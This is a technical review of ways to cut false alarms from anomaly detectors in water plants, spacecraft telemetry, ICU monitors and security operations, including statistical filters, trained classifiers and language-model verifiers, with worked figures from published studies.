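In GiBy (short for giant-step baby-step), Venugopalan and Adepu built a detector from simple limits instead of adding an explanation program to one that is hard to interpret. When a reading breaks a limit, that limit is the explanation.

GiBy groups the normal data for each sensor by the state of the nearest valves and pumps. For example, the first tank's level depends on an inlet valve that can be open, closed or moving, and on a pump that can be on or off, which makes six combinations. For each combination, the program records the lowest and highest level in the training data (the giant step) and the lowest and highest change from one second to the next (the baby step). It also checks for unusual runs of readings over 5 to 100 seconds.

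In one hypothetical example, the level normally rises by between 0.0011 and 0.1570 mm a second when the valve is closed and the pump is off, so a drop of 1.5316 mm breaks the lower limit. GiBy reports the sensor, the time, the state of the valve and pump, and the limit that the reading broke. It also flags any combination of valve and pump states that never occurred in training, so it catches some of the contradictory combinations that ECOD misses. A check takes less than a millisecond per sensor.

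On SWaT, GiBy detected 33 of 44 attack entries (an attack on several devices can have several entries). Venugopalan and Adepu exclude two of the missed entries, which involved devices without usable training data, and report 33 of 42, or about 79 percent. The abstract instead gives an accuracy of 97.72 percent, which doesn't count an attack as an anomaly if the readings stay within the learned limits. Ten of the 11 misses therefore count as correct results, including an attack that switched on an acid pump and wasted the chemical while the acidity reading stayed normal. The 79 percent is the relevant figure for an operator who wants to know about tampering.

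Venugopalan and Adepu do not report a measured false-alarm rate. They expect false alarms to become rare as the training data cover more of the plant's normal behaviour. That is plausible, but widening a limit also gives an attacker more room to act undetected. They describe one attack that would escape the detector. Suppose a pump should stop when the tank level falls to 10 mm, and an attacker adds a further 0.01 mm to the level reading every second. After 200 seconds, the reading is 11.9 mm but the true level is 9.9 mm, and the pump is running dry.

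### Turning a score into a false-alarm rate

An ECOD score of 9.9 or a DeepSVDD distance of 4 does not tell the designer how often normal data would score as high. A method called conformal inference answers this for almost any detector. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the procedure:

1. Train the detector on one part of the normal data.
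2. Score n other normal windows, the calibration set.
3. Score the new window and count the calibration windows that score at least as high.
4. Compute p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 calibration windows score at least as high as the new window, then p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. If the new window is normal, the probability that p is at or below any chosen level t is at most t. So a designer who flags windows with p at or below 0.01 gets a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent, even without knowing how the detector works.

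This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that assigned scores at random would also satisfy it, with a recall of 1 percent. The size of the calibration set also limits how strict the threshold can be, because p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 calibration windows.

In addition, the guarantee holds only on average across the calibration sets the designer might have collected, and a plant has just one. Bates and colleagues show that with 1,600 calibration windows and a target of 1 percent, the true false-alarm rate could well exceed 1.5 percent. They offer an adjustment that makes the guarantee hold for, say, 90 percent of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration windows, the adjustment raises a p-value of about 0.025 to about 0.038. The detector then flags fewer normal windows, but it also flags fewer real faults.

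### Controlling the share of false alarms

In the worked example, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent still gave a precision of 0.9 percent. The false discovery rate is closer to what an operator cares about. It is the expected share of flagged windows that are normal, where a batch with no flags counts as zero.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a chosen level α. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m windows from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the windows with the k smallest p-values. The next table shows a made-up batch of ten windows with α = 0.1.

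| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.05 | No | No |
| 6 to 10 | 0.21 to 0.93 | 0.06 to 0.10 | No | No |

The procedure flags the third window even though it exceeds its own limit, because the fourth is within its limit.

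The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works. But the dependence invalidates Fisher's combination test, a standard way to pool p-values and test whether a batch contains anything abnormal. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a Fisher test designed to raise a false alarm on 5 percent of normal batches raises one on about 20 percent.

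Rare faults are hard for the procedure to detect. In a day's batch of 10,000 windows with α = 0.1, a single abnormal window needs a p-value of at most 0.00001 (0.1/10,000). That requires at least 99,999 calibration windows, or ten days of normal data, and the fault must score higher than all of them. A fault that lasts for 20 windows is easier to detect. If all 20 score high, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0002.

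With a false discovery rate of 10 percent, more than 10 percent of the alarms over a year can still be false. On a day without faults, every alarm is false, so the guarantee only limits the share of such days with any alarm to one in ten. If the plant has a fault on one day in 100, the operator could face about ten days of false alarms for every day with a real one. This is still far better than 100 false alarms every day, but it leaves many for later stages to remove.

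The procedure can't choose its cut-off until the batch is complete, which is a problem if an operator needs to act within minutes. Hourly batches are faster, but up to 2.4 of them a day could contain false alarms.

### When normal behaviour changes

These guarantees require new normal windows to come from the same distribution as the calibration windows. More precisely, the p-value is valid if the windows are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also assumes that normal windows are independent of each other.

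A working plant can easily violate both assumptions. Readings ten seconds apart resemble each other, and normal behaviour drifts as pumps wear, filters clog and the water gets warmer in summer. If the share of normal windows above the threshold rises from 1 percent during calibration to 5 percent, the worked example has 500 false alarms a day instead of 100. The formula would still give each window above the threshold a p-value below 0.01. GiBy's fixed limits have the same weakness, and Venugopalan and Adepu exclude sensor drift and maintenance from the scope of their work.

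*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on guarantees for generative design, cites extensions of conformal p-values to covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes in a way that the designer can estimate. These extensions give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current ones. A plant could, for example, rely more on last summer's data when the water is warm. The weighting would not help with kinds of normal operation missing from the calibration data, such as the first week with a new pump.

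A simpler remedy is to replace old calibration windows with recent ones. This works for gradual wear, but only if someone checks that the recent data are normal. Otherwise, a leak that grows slowly over several months would enter the calibration set, and the detector would stop flagging it.

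## Filtering candidates by persistence, corroboration and trained classifiers

Some filters use fixed rules about how long an abnormality lasts, whether other sensors confirm it, or whether the readings are physically consistent. Others are classifiers trained on past alarms.

### Persistence

A persistence rule passes a candidate only if the detector flagged at least m of the last n windows. This removes brief disturbances such as electrical noise, but also real faults that are equally brief.

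Suppose the rule is three out of five, and the detector flags 1 percent of normal windows. If its errors are independent from one window to the next, the probability that it flags at least three of five normal windows is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

In the worked example, false alarms fall from 100 a day to about one every ten days. If a fault lasts for five windows and the detector flags each with probability 0.95, the fault passes the rule 99.9 percent of the time. The rule catches faint faults much less often. If the detector flags only 30 percent of a fault's windows, the chance of at least three flags in any given five windows is 16 percent. A fault that lasts for one window, as in the original example, never passes.

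The rule also delays the alarm. With ten-second windows, the third flag comes 20 to 40 seconds after the first.

The thousandfold drop in false alarms is a best case, because false flags tend to cluster. If the 100 flagged windows come from ten disturbances of ten windows each, all ten disturbances pass the rule.

Hospital monitors have persistence built into their alarm definitions. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) lists the definitions for a competition on false heart alarms in intensive care. Extreme tachycardia, for example, requires a heart rate above 140 beats per minute for 17 consecutive beats, which takes about seven seconds. An American standard requires the alarm within ten seconds of onset, which leaves little room for a longer persistence rule.

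### Corroboration from other signals

A corroboration rule passes a candidate only if other signals about the same component also look abnormal. One way to combine the signals is the noisy-OR formula, which at least one security pipeline also uses. Each abnormal signal has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how strongly it suggests a fault. The combined score r starts at 0, and each abnormal signal raises it:

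new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

For example, a pump might have weights of 0.5 for vibration, 0.4 for temperature and 0.3 for motor current. Abnormal vibration alone gives r = 0.5. If the temperature is abnormal too, r = 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and if all three are abnormal, r = 0.79. With the threshold at 0.6, no single signal is enough. A candidate passes if vibration and either of the other signals are abnormal, but temperature and current together reach only 0.58.

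The filter removes glitches in single sensors but also loses real faults that affect only one signal. It also depends on the signals being independent. Two vibration sensors on the same faulty cable would give r = 0.75 even if nothing was wrong with the pump. Many weak signals can also add up. For example, ten with a weight of 0.1 each give r = 0.65.

The score r is not the probability of a fault. In the worked example, precision is 0.009 when one detector flags a window and 0.47 when two independent detectors do. Noisy-OR with a weight of 0.009 for each detector gives only 0.018, because the formula does not account for how rarely two independent detectors raise a false flag at once. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold by testing it on known faults and known false candidates.

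In intensive care, a second signal can help identify false alarms. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms Using Different Methods of Probability and Class Assignment* points out that if an electrode falls off a patient, the electrocardiogram (ECG) shows no heartbeat, just as if the heart had stopped. A blood-pressure sensor would still show a pulse. Clifford, Silva and colleagues gave entrants in the competition a sample program based on this idea, which suppressed an alarm if a clean pulse or pressure signal contradicted it. Clifford reports in *False alarm reduction in critical care* that the program kept 86 percent of true alarms but suppressed only 38 percent of false ones. The organisers had warned that it was particularly unsuitable for two of the five alarm types, both for arrhythmias that start in the heart's lower chambers.

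### Physical rules

A physical rule compares several readings with a known relation between them. For a water tank,

expected change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area of the tank

The water level in a tank with an area of 2 square metres, an inflow of 1 litre per second and no outflow should rise by 5 mm in ten seconds. If the sensor reports a fall of 20 mm, the reading is 25 mm below the expected level, and the filter passes the candidate. If the detector flagged the window only because the inflow was unusually high, and the level rose by the expected amount, the filter discards the candidate.

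This rule finds leaks and false sensor readings, but it misses any fault whose readings still satisfy the equation. A valve that sticks open and slowly overfills the tank produces consistent readings, and so does an attacker who falsifies the level and the flow together. The designer needs a separate limit on the level to catch the stuck valve.

Checking the balance over a longer period helps detect slow tampering. In the attack that Venugopalan and Adepu described, the level reading drifts by 0.01 mm a second, which adds up to 0.1 mm in ten seconds and 36 mm in an hour. The tolerance also has to grow with the period, since a flow meter with a 1 percent error would account for 18 mm of the 36 mm.

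Inconsistent readings can count for or against a candidate. In the water plant, a level sensor that contradicts the flow meters may be under attack, so the filter should pass the candidate. In intensive care, an ECG that contradicts the pulse usually means a loose electrode, so the filter should suppress the alarm. The designer has to decide whether a bad sensor is itself a fault that the operator needs to know about.

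### Pruning candidates from NASA spacecraft

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known early test of a filter on real equipment. It used data from the Curiosity rover on Mars and SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. A neural network predicted the next value in each of 82 channels of readings, and smoothed prediction errors above a threshold became the candidates. The team knew of 105 real anomalies from NASA's incident reports.

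The filter, called pruning, sorts the candidates by their highest error, from largest to smallest. It adds the highest normal error (the highest one below the threshold) to the end of the list, then calculates the percentage drop at each step. It keeps every candidate above the last drop that exceeds a set minimum and discards the rest. In one example, two candidates peak at 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the highest normal error is 0.00994, so the drops are 23 and 7 percent. With a minimum of 10 percent, the filter keeps the first candidate and discards the second, whose peak is only slightly above the highest normal error.

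With a minimum drop of 13 percent, pruning raised precision from 48.9 to 87.5 percent and lowered recall from 84.8 to 80.0 percent. It removed about 81 of 93 false candidates and lost five real anomalies, all from the satellite. By the earlier break-even calculation, pruning was worthwhile if a missed anomaly did less harm than about 16 false alarms.

Hundman and colleagues warn that their precision figures are too optimistic because they tested only the five days around each known anomaly and left out channels where nothing had happened. In a pilot that monitored more than 700 of the satellite's channels, false alarms were still a major obstacle to adoption, and even a couple could discourage engineers. The team therefore added a minimum score for noisy channels, set near the highest score of the false alarms that engineers had confirmed. This filter also removes any real fault that scores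 as low as those false alarms.

Later work shows that the benefit of pruning depends on the spacecraft. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) tested an adapted version of the NASA detector. On six channels from one mission, pruning raised precision from 0.148 to 0.999 but cut recall from 0.894 to 0.424.

That fall in recall is less worrying because most of the real events that pruning discarded were probably planned, such as manoeuvres and resets. The test counted unusual planned events as events to detect because none of the detectors could distinguish them from anomalies. On the mission's anomalies alone, the pruned detector had an F0.5 score of 0.968. F0.5 combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight, and a score that high requires recall of at least about 86 percent.

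A second mission had 613 planned events and only 31 anomalies. No algorithm could accurately pick out the nine anomalies in the test data. Kotowski and colleagues explain that a reset is an anomaly unless an operator commanded it, so a filter would have to check the command log.

### Classifiers for intensive-care alarms

A trained classifier learns from past alarms that experts have labelled as true or false. Its input is usually the sensor data around the alarm, and its output is a probability that the alarm is real. It can find combinations of clues that no written rule covers, but it tends to reject real faults that resemble the false alarms in its training data.

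The best-known comparison is the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015, the competition that supplied the sample program. Entrants wrote programs that examined recordings of alarms bedside monitors had already raised and decided which to suppress. The organisers collected 1,250 alarms from four hospitals, published 750 for training and kept 500 hidden for testing. Each recording included the five minutes before the alarm, with two ECG leads and at least one pulse or blood-pressure signal. At least two experts reviewed every alarm. Of the 500 test alarms, 157 were true and 343 were false.

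The scoring formula was

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

where TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN false alarms suppressed, FP false alarms kept and FN true alarms suppressed. A program that suppressed nothing would score 31.4. The factor of five makes a lost true alarm expensive, although at a score of about 80 each one costs only as much as four or so false alarms. For a life-threatening arrhythmia, that is a mild penalty.

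Thirty-eight teams took part. Plesinger and colleagues won the real-time event with a score of 81.39, keeping 92 percent of true alarms and suppressing 88 percent of false ones. Fallet and colleagues won a second event, in which programs could also use the 30 seconds after the alarm, with a score of 85.04. They kept 99 percent of true alarms and suppressed 80 percent of false ones, compared with 94 and 77 percent in real time, so the extra data mainly helped the team keep true alarms. But only half of the test recordings included the extra 30 seconds, so the 1 percent of true alarms lost is about one alarm.

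Voting helped if the entries being combined were good. A majority vote of 13 leading entries scored 84.26 in real time, whereas a vote of all 38 teams' entries scored 60.15. Clifford reports that the organisers tried every number of voters and that 13 gave the highest score, so 84.26 is somewhat optimistic.

### Results since the challenge

The highest published score on the 2015 data is 83.08, according to *SigmaMedStat* (Ramachandran, 2026), and was achieved by Au-Yeung and colleagues with a random-forest classifier (a vote of many decision trees). Ramachandran's own classifier, tested on 498 of the public recordings, classified 76.5 percent of the alarms correctly but suppressed 65 of the 158 true alarms. It would score about 50 by the challenge formula.

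Ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, was the hardest alarm to classify in 2015. Researchers have since built a larger dataset, VTaC, with 5,037 of these alarms, 1,441 of them true. In *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026) report a real-time score of 85.08 for their classifier, averaged over five training runs. The previous best in their comparison was 80.08. Their classifier kept 96 percent of true alarms, and its precision implies that it suppressed about 87 percent of false ones.

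Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues trained the network both to classify the alarm and to reconstruct the patient's blood pressure through a simple model of blood flow in the arteries. A loose electrode disturbs the ECG without producing a matching pressure wave, so the network learned to give such disturbances less weight. They credit the physics for most of the improvement, but their comparison makes this doubtful. The same network scored 81.71 without any reconstruction, 84.16 with an ordinary reconstruction that used no physics, and 85.08 with the physical model. The 0.92-point gain from the physics is smaller than the variation between training runs.

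*Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola et al., 2025) presents a classifier that kept 94 percent of true alarms with 95 percent precision, according to the same comparison. The classifier used data from after the alarm, so its results belong with the retrospective ones.

In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) describe a system that can defer an alarm for review as well as keep or suppress it. They chose the suppression threshold so that, with 95 percent confidence, at most 5 percent of suppressed alarms would be real. On the test set of 482 alarms, the system suppressed 74.8 percent of the false alarms and 1.5 percent of the true ones, or about two out of 137. Raising the limit to 10 percent increased these figures to 87.4 and 8.8 percent. That removed about 43 more false alarms but lost ten more true ones, a much worse ratio than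 at the 5 percent limit.

The next table applies the earlier break-even test to these filters. The test sets differ, so small differences mean little.

| Filter | True alarms kept | False alarms suppressed | Pays if a missed arrhythmia costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 real-time winner | 92% | 88% | 24 false alarms |
| 2015 vote of 13 entries | 94% | 90% | 33 false alarms |
| Ramachandran | 59% | 85% | 4 false alarms |
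| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues | 96% | 87% | about 50 false alarms |
| Syed and Yasaei, 5% limit | 98.5% | 75% | about 130 false alarms |

About three in ten alarms in these datasets are true, a far higher share than among alarms from a plant's anomaly detector. In the worked example, a filter with the 2015 winner's pass rates would raise precision from 0.9 percent to only about 7 percent.

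### When the plant, the sensors or normal use changes

A persistence rule can fail abruptly if the detector starts to flag more normal windows. If drift raises the share flagged from 1 to 5 percent, as in the earlier example, the three-out-of-five rule passes about 12 false candidates a day instead of 0.1. Requiring four out of five reduces this to 0.3 a day but lengthens the delay and misses more faint faults.

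Corroboration fails when the second sensor is missing or wrong. In cross-validation, 2.9 percent of the alarms that Syed and Yasaei's system suppressed were real when all signals were present, but 7.5 percent were real when there was no usable pulse signal. The system stayed within the 5 percent limit on average but exceeded it for this group. Since only 6 percent of alarms lacked a pulse signal, a hospital could stop suppressing those alarms.

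A sensor that sends bad data does more harm than one the system knows is missing. When Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues removed the blood-pressure signal, their score fell by 1.33 points, but when they replaced the signal with random noise, the score fell by 4.98. The filter therefore needs to check signal quality and mark a bad sensor as unavailable.

Physical rules need new constants whenever someone replaces a pump or recalibrates a meter. For the tank in the example, a flow meter that reads 5 percent too high creates a discrepancy of 15 mm every ten minutes. Recalibrating the meter is a better remedy than widening the tolerance, which would stop the false alarms but also hide a leak of the same size.

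Classifiers are the slowest to retune because they need newly labelled alarms. Syed and Yasaei estimate that their 5 percent limit would need about 4,000 labelled alarms to hold reliably when the system chooses among 885 possible rules. A control room that labels ten alarms a day would take more than a year to collect that many. Choosing among fewer rules would require fewer labelled alarms, because each additional rule gives the system another chance to pick one that looks safe by luck.

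In the meantime, a plant can use simpler filters. *Trident* (Pan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software for managing large computing jobs that does this. After a configuration change, the software discards its old measurements and filters new ones with simple rules until it has enough data to use its statistical model again. A water plant with a new pump could similarly rely on persistence and a recalibrated flow balance until engineers have labelled enough alarms. The NASA team retrained its prediction networks every three days, but retraining updates the detector and doesn't replace the engineers' judgements about which alarms were false.

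Those judgements cover only the alarms that reached an operator, so engineers cannot use them to identify real faults that the filter discarded. Engineers can examine a random sample of discarded candidates, but lost faults are rare among them. If a filter discards 90 false candidates and 0.095 real faults a day, checking five discarded candidates a day would find a lost fault about once every six months. Engineers can learn much sooner whether the filter discards real faults by replaying recordings of known faults through it, provided the recordings still resemble the plant's current behaviour.

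## Language models that check candidates

A language model can check candidates without any labelled alarms, whereas a trained classifier may need thousands before engineers can trust it to discard candidates. Instead, an engineer can describe in ordinary words how the plant normally behaves and supply the maintenance log. The model can also combine different kinds of evidence, such as a chart, a log entry and a list of who owns which computer. Language models are slow and expensive, so designers usually place them last. In published tests they have removed many false alarms, but most have also discarded a substantial share of the real faults.

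### From evidence to verdict

A program gathers evidence about a candidate, asks the language model a question about it, and applies a fixed rule to the answer. For a tank whose level looks wrong, the evidence might be a chart of the last ten minutes, the level the detector predicted, the state of the valves, and any maintenance entries for it. The program asks whether the readings have a harmless explanation, and requires a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the evidence behind the verdict. The rule might discard the candidate if the verdict is "harmless" with a confidence of at least 0.9. All other candidates go to the operator, and the program can mark the doubtful ones as undecided.

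*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) applies this procedure to computer security. The model receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and details of the people and devices involved. It returns a verdict, a confidence and the identifiers of the events it relied on. In the basic version, a verdict of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert. The program can use the identifiers to check that the cited events exist. They always did in Canale's tests, so the model's mistakes came from misjudging real evidence.

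In a video system called Cerberus, the model describes what it sees instead of giving a verdict, and a formula compares the description with rules about normal behaviour. In O-VAD, the system for industrial videos, the model first identifies the process and states what would count as a failure, then compares the video with that standard. If a candidate needs a second look, the model checks whether the supposed fault is a normal part of the process.

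### A test on charts

In *Refining Time Series Anomaly Detectors using Large Language Models*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team that analysed the Illinois alerts) tested whether a language model can reject false candidates from a chart. They used 18 recordings, including heartbeats and electricity demand, each with one known anomaly. A simple detector compared each stretch of a recording with similar stretches of normal data and flagged those that differed most. Of its 168 candidates, 39 overlapped with an anomaly and 129 were false.

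For each candidate, the program drew the readings in blue over a similar normal stretch in green and asked a language model whether the two curves had the same shape at the beginning, middle and end. In some runs it also supplied a short description, for example that the recording contained normal heartbeats and a common type of extra beat. The program asked five times and took the majority answer. It discarded the candidate if the curves matched each other and any description supplied. One model received the readings as numbers instead of a chart.

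| Model | Description supplied | False candidates removed | Real candidates kept | Anomalies still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B, chart | Yes | 26% | 85% | 17 of 18 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, chart | No | 58% | 67% | 14 of 18 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, chart | Yes | 48% | 85% | 16 of 18 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, chart | No | 5.4% | 100% | 18 of 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, numbers | Yes | 5.4% | 97% | 17 of 18 |
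| Llama 3.3 70B, numbers | No | 0% | 100% | 18 of 18 |

The model that removed the most false candidates also missed four anomalies, slightly more than a fifth of the total, though Yang and colleagues describe this as almost a fifth. Two versions kept every anomaly, but one removed only about seven of the 129 false candidates and the other removed none because it classified every candidate as real. The paper's introduction claims that the method improves precision without compromising recall, but this is true only of the version that removed about seven false candidates.

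The 11B model with a description offered a more useful compromise. It removed about 62 false candidates but also two real anomalies, and precision rose from 23 to about 33 percent. Using it was worthwhile if missing one anomaly did less harm than about 31 false alarms.

When the description was added, the larger of the two models that read charts discarded fewer candidates, while the smaller one went from discarding almost none to discarding about half of the false ones. An engineer therefore can't assume that more context makes a verifier safer, and needs to test each model with and without the description.

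The test used only 18 recordings, and four of them supplied 115 of the 129 false candidates, so the removal rates depend mostly on how each model handled those four. The team also set the detector's window and threshold using the known anomalies, which an engineer could not do in a working plant. The Llama 3.2 models date from 2024, and newer models may well read charts better.

### Better evidence, better verdicts

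The evidence a program gathers can matter more than how the model reasons about it. O-VAD tracks each object through the video and records how it changes, for example when a tube deforms and then leaks. When Yuan and colleagues removed this tracking, the model judged every video of sticky rollers, liquids and screws to be normal, so recall fell to zero for those categories. It fell to 3 percent for rubber bands. Replacing the detailed reasoning steps with a simple instruction to think step by step had a much smaller effect.

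Giving O-VAD more evidence did not always help. A short summary of the whole video made it much better at recognising sticky rollers but slightly worse at recognising faulty screws. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a loose or misaligned screw is a small, local fault, so a general summary distracts from it. Even with all its evidence, O-VAD ranked an abnormal video above a normal one only 58 percent of the time on average across 22 kinds of object, where guessing would give 50 percent. Some faults, such as a magnet that has lost its magnetism, may leave no visible sign, in which case checking the same frames again cannot reveal them.

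Fresh evidence helped a language model check a scanner's findings in the website study. Sun and colleagues sent each suspicious request to the website again and showed the model the new response. The model then removed 10 of the 21 false findings, compared with 7 when it had only the response the scanner had stored.

The model also needed site-specific instructions. One of the two practice websites produced an error page unrelated to security. When Sun and colleagues took the instruction about this page out of their most detailed prompt, the model removed five false findings instead of ten. An engineer who moves a verifier to a new plant would probably have to write similar instructions about that plant's quirks.

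### Describing a scene instead of judging it

*Cerberus* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reduces computation by showing a large model only a few frames. It first drops frames in which nothing moves. A small model then compares each remaining frame with two sets of short sentences. One set contains rules about normal behaviour at that location, which language models wrote after seeing normal footage. The other contains 339 general action labels.

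The system takes the five sentences that best match the frame, adds the similarity of each normal rule and subtracts that of each action label. For example, if two normal rules match with similarities of 0.31 and 0.29, and three action labels match with 0.30, 0.28 and 0.27, the score is 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25. If the score is below the threshold, the frame becomes a candidate. A larger model then describes the frame, and the system scores the description in the same way to reach a decision.

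Zheng and colleagues compared the stages on campus footage, to which they had added copies of normal frames until 1 percent of the frames were abnormal.

| Stages used | Abnormal frame ranked above a normal one | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 67.9% | 0.45 hours |
| Large model on every frame | 84.2% | 14.63 hours |
| Both stages | 82.7% | 0.69 hours |

The Cerberus cascade saved 95 percent of the computing time, with a small loss in ranking performance. Its advertised accuracy of 97.2 percent is its ranking score as a percentage of a much slower system's score, not the percentage of frames that Cerberus classified correctly.

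On the same kind of footage, Cerberus found 48 percent of the abnormal frames with 89 percent precision. On a harder dataset, it found 41 percent with 68 percent precision. The filter was set to keep more than 95 percent of abnormal frames, so most of the missed frames were lost later, when the system scored the large model's descriptions. A system may still detect an incident even if it misses half of the frames.

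The precision figures are harder to defend because about 42 percent of the campus test frames were abnormal. If only 1 percent had been abnormal, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 10 percent instead of 89 percent.

A plant could copy the way Cerberus improves its filter. When the large model judges a candidate frame to be normal, the system can use that frame to write better rules for the filter, which then passes on fewer frames of that kind. But if the large model mistakenly dismissed a real fault, the system would also use that fault as an example of normal behaviour when writing the rules.

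### One verdict for a group of candidates

Security tools often merge similar findings into one alert to save reading time. If the verifier then gives one verdict per alert, it must accept or reject all the findings in it together. If an alert contains six real findings and four false ones, the verifier must either keep the four false findings or lose the six real ones.

This happened in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. The scanner's 91 findings formed about 30 alerts, and all 21 false findings were in about five alerts that also contained real ones. They tried six models and several prompts. With one verdict per alert, the best result was nine false findings removed and 25 of the 70 real ones lost. With one verdict per finding, a simple prompt and a more detailed one each removed ten false findings, but the simple prompt lost 22 real ones and the detailed prompt lost 16.

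The best achievable result with separate verdicts is at least as good as with grouped ones, because the model can still give every finding in a group the same verdict. In practice, separating the findings removed one more false finding and lost three fewer real ones, a difference too small to prove much. The improvement from the detailed prompt was not statistically significant either. Separate verdicts also took about three times as many calls to the model.

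Related alerts can still be useful as evidence. GARNET, the alert-reduction system, joins alerts and log entries into a graph of users, accounts and processes. Gong and colleagues have a language model follow the connections one at a time, and ask it whether the path so far contains malicious behaviour and whether the next connection belongs to the attack. For example, a switch between two user accounts might look harmless alone but suspicious when followed by an attempt to read the system's password file. In a second pass, the model removes any connection that the attack path does not need.

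On six simulated attacks, GARNET cut false positives by 52 to 100 percent, with an average of 80 percent. It kept 55 percent of real alerts in the only attack for which Gong and colleagues report this figure. Without the second pass, it kept 81 percent but did not reduce false positives at all.

Some of the lost alerts may have been duplicates, because the second pass looks for the shortest complete account of an attack. Losing a duplicate matters little if the analyst still sees the attack. But the results count only alerts, so they don't show whether any attack lost all of its alerts.

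A high removal rate can be misleading, because a program that discards every alert also removes every false positive. In four of the six attacks in the same study, a general-purpose GPT model used for comparison removed between 91 and 98 percent of false positives but had an F1 score of zero, which means that it kept no real alerts.

### A simulated company under attack

Canale counted the attacks that the earlier stages had detected but that had no alerts left after the verifying model's decisions. The study is a single-author preprint that uses mostly simulated data and tests a design Canale had proposed in an earlier essay.

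The simulation imitates the infrastructure that Google has described in public. In the standard version, 200 people use 343 devices, with about 415,000 events a day recorded across 35 kinds of log. Canale wrote 26 types of attack, including stolen sessions, misuse of emergency privileges and the copying of data. The simulation also contains harmless activity that resembles these attacks, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an incident. Canale tuned the detection rules when 16 of the attack types existed, and wrote the other ten afterwards to test how well the system handled attacks it had not been prepared for.

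Canale judged each pipeline mainly by the share of attacks it found while raising at most ten false alarms a day. In the version that tested the language models, detectors turned about 422,500 events a day into 4,700 signals. A program then combined related signals with the noisy-OR formula, giving less weight to rules that fired often, which left about 85 alerts a day for the language model to check.

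In the main test of the models, the simulated company was attacked 73 times in a day and a half. The earlier stages detected 39 of the attacks and raised 32.7 false alarms a day. The next table shows the results when different versions of Google's Gemini checked the alerts. Its last column applies the report's break-even test.

| Verifier | False alarms a day | Detected attacks erased | Attacks still visible | Pays if a missed attack costs less than |
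|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | | 53% | |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 | 30% | 2.6 false alarms |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, limited authority | 7.3 | 11 of 39 | 38% | 3.5 false alarms |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 | 37% | 3.7 false alarms |
| Gemini 4, severe signals bypass it | 2.0 | 9 of 39 | 41% | 5.1 false alarms |
| Gemini 4 with investigation tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 | 41% | 3.9 false alarms |

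When the two models checked every alert and could close any of them, they removed about 90 percent of the false alarms but also 31 to 44 percent of the detected attacks. Taking away the tables that link people to their devices and accounts made the results worse. With flash-lite, the share of attacks still visible fell from 30 to 21 percent, and the number of false alarms did not fall.

As in the website study, the break-even points are low partly because real cases were so common. A company with one detectable attack a month would avoid about 900 false alarms a month and miss an average of 0.31 to 0.44 attacks. The break-even point would be between 2,000 and 3,000 false alarms per missed attack. That trade might be acceptable for a minor intrusion, but not for the theft of customer data.

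Raising the threshold of the earlier stages can also meet the alarm budget, with less computation than a language model needs. In simpler simulations, this reduced recall from 62 to 49 percent, a loss of about a fifth of the detected attacks. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed. Still, anyone who adds a verifier should check that it loses fewer faults than a higher threshold would at the same number of false alarms.

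### A fixed policy around the model

Canale then built a complete pipeline that restricts which alerts the model may close. Some rare and severe signals go straight to the analysts, as does any alert with a combined risk score of 0.9 or more. The model examines the rest and can close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

The earlier stages also changed. They now use tuned rules and spread the evidence of an attack across linked people, devices and accounts, so one attack often raises several alerts. These changes had a larger effect than any restriction on the model. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept alerts for 37 percent of attacks when it checked alerts from the older combining program, and for 67 percent when it checked alerts from the new one. Both versions raised 3.3 false alarms a day.

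Canale tested the complete pipeline on three simulations containing a total of 209 attacks. The stages before the language model detected 127 of them, or 61 percent, with 17.8 false alarms a day. Of those 127, 102 would have reached the analysts whatever the model decided, so only 25 depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 and reduced false alarms to 5.8 a day.

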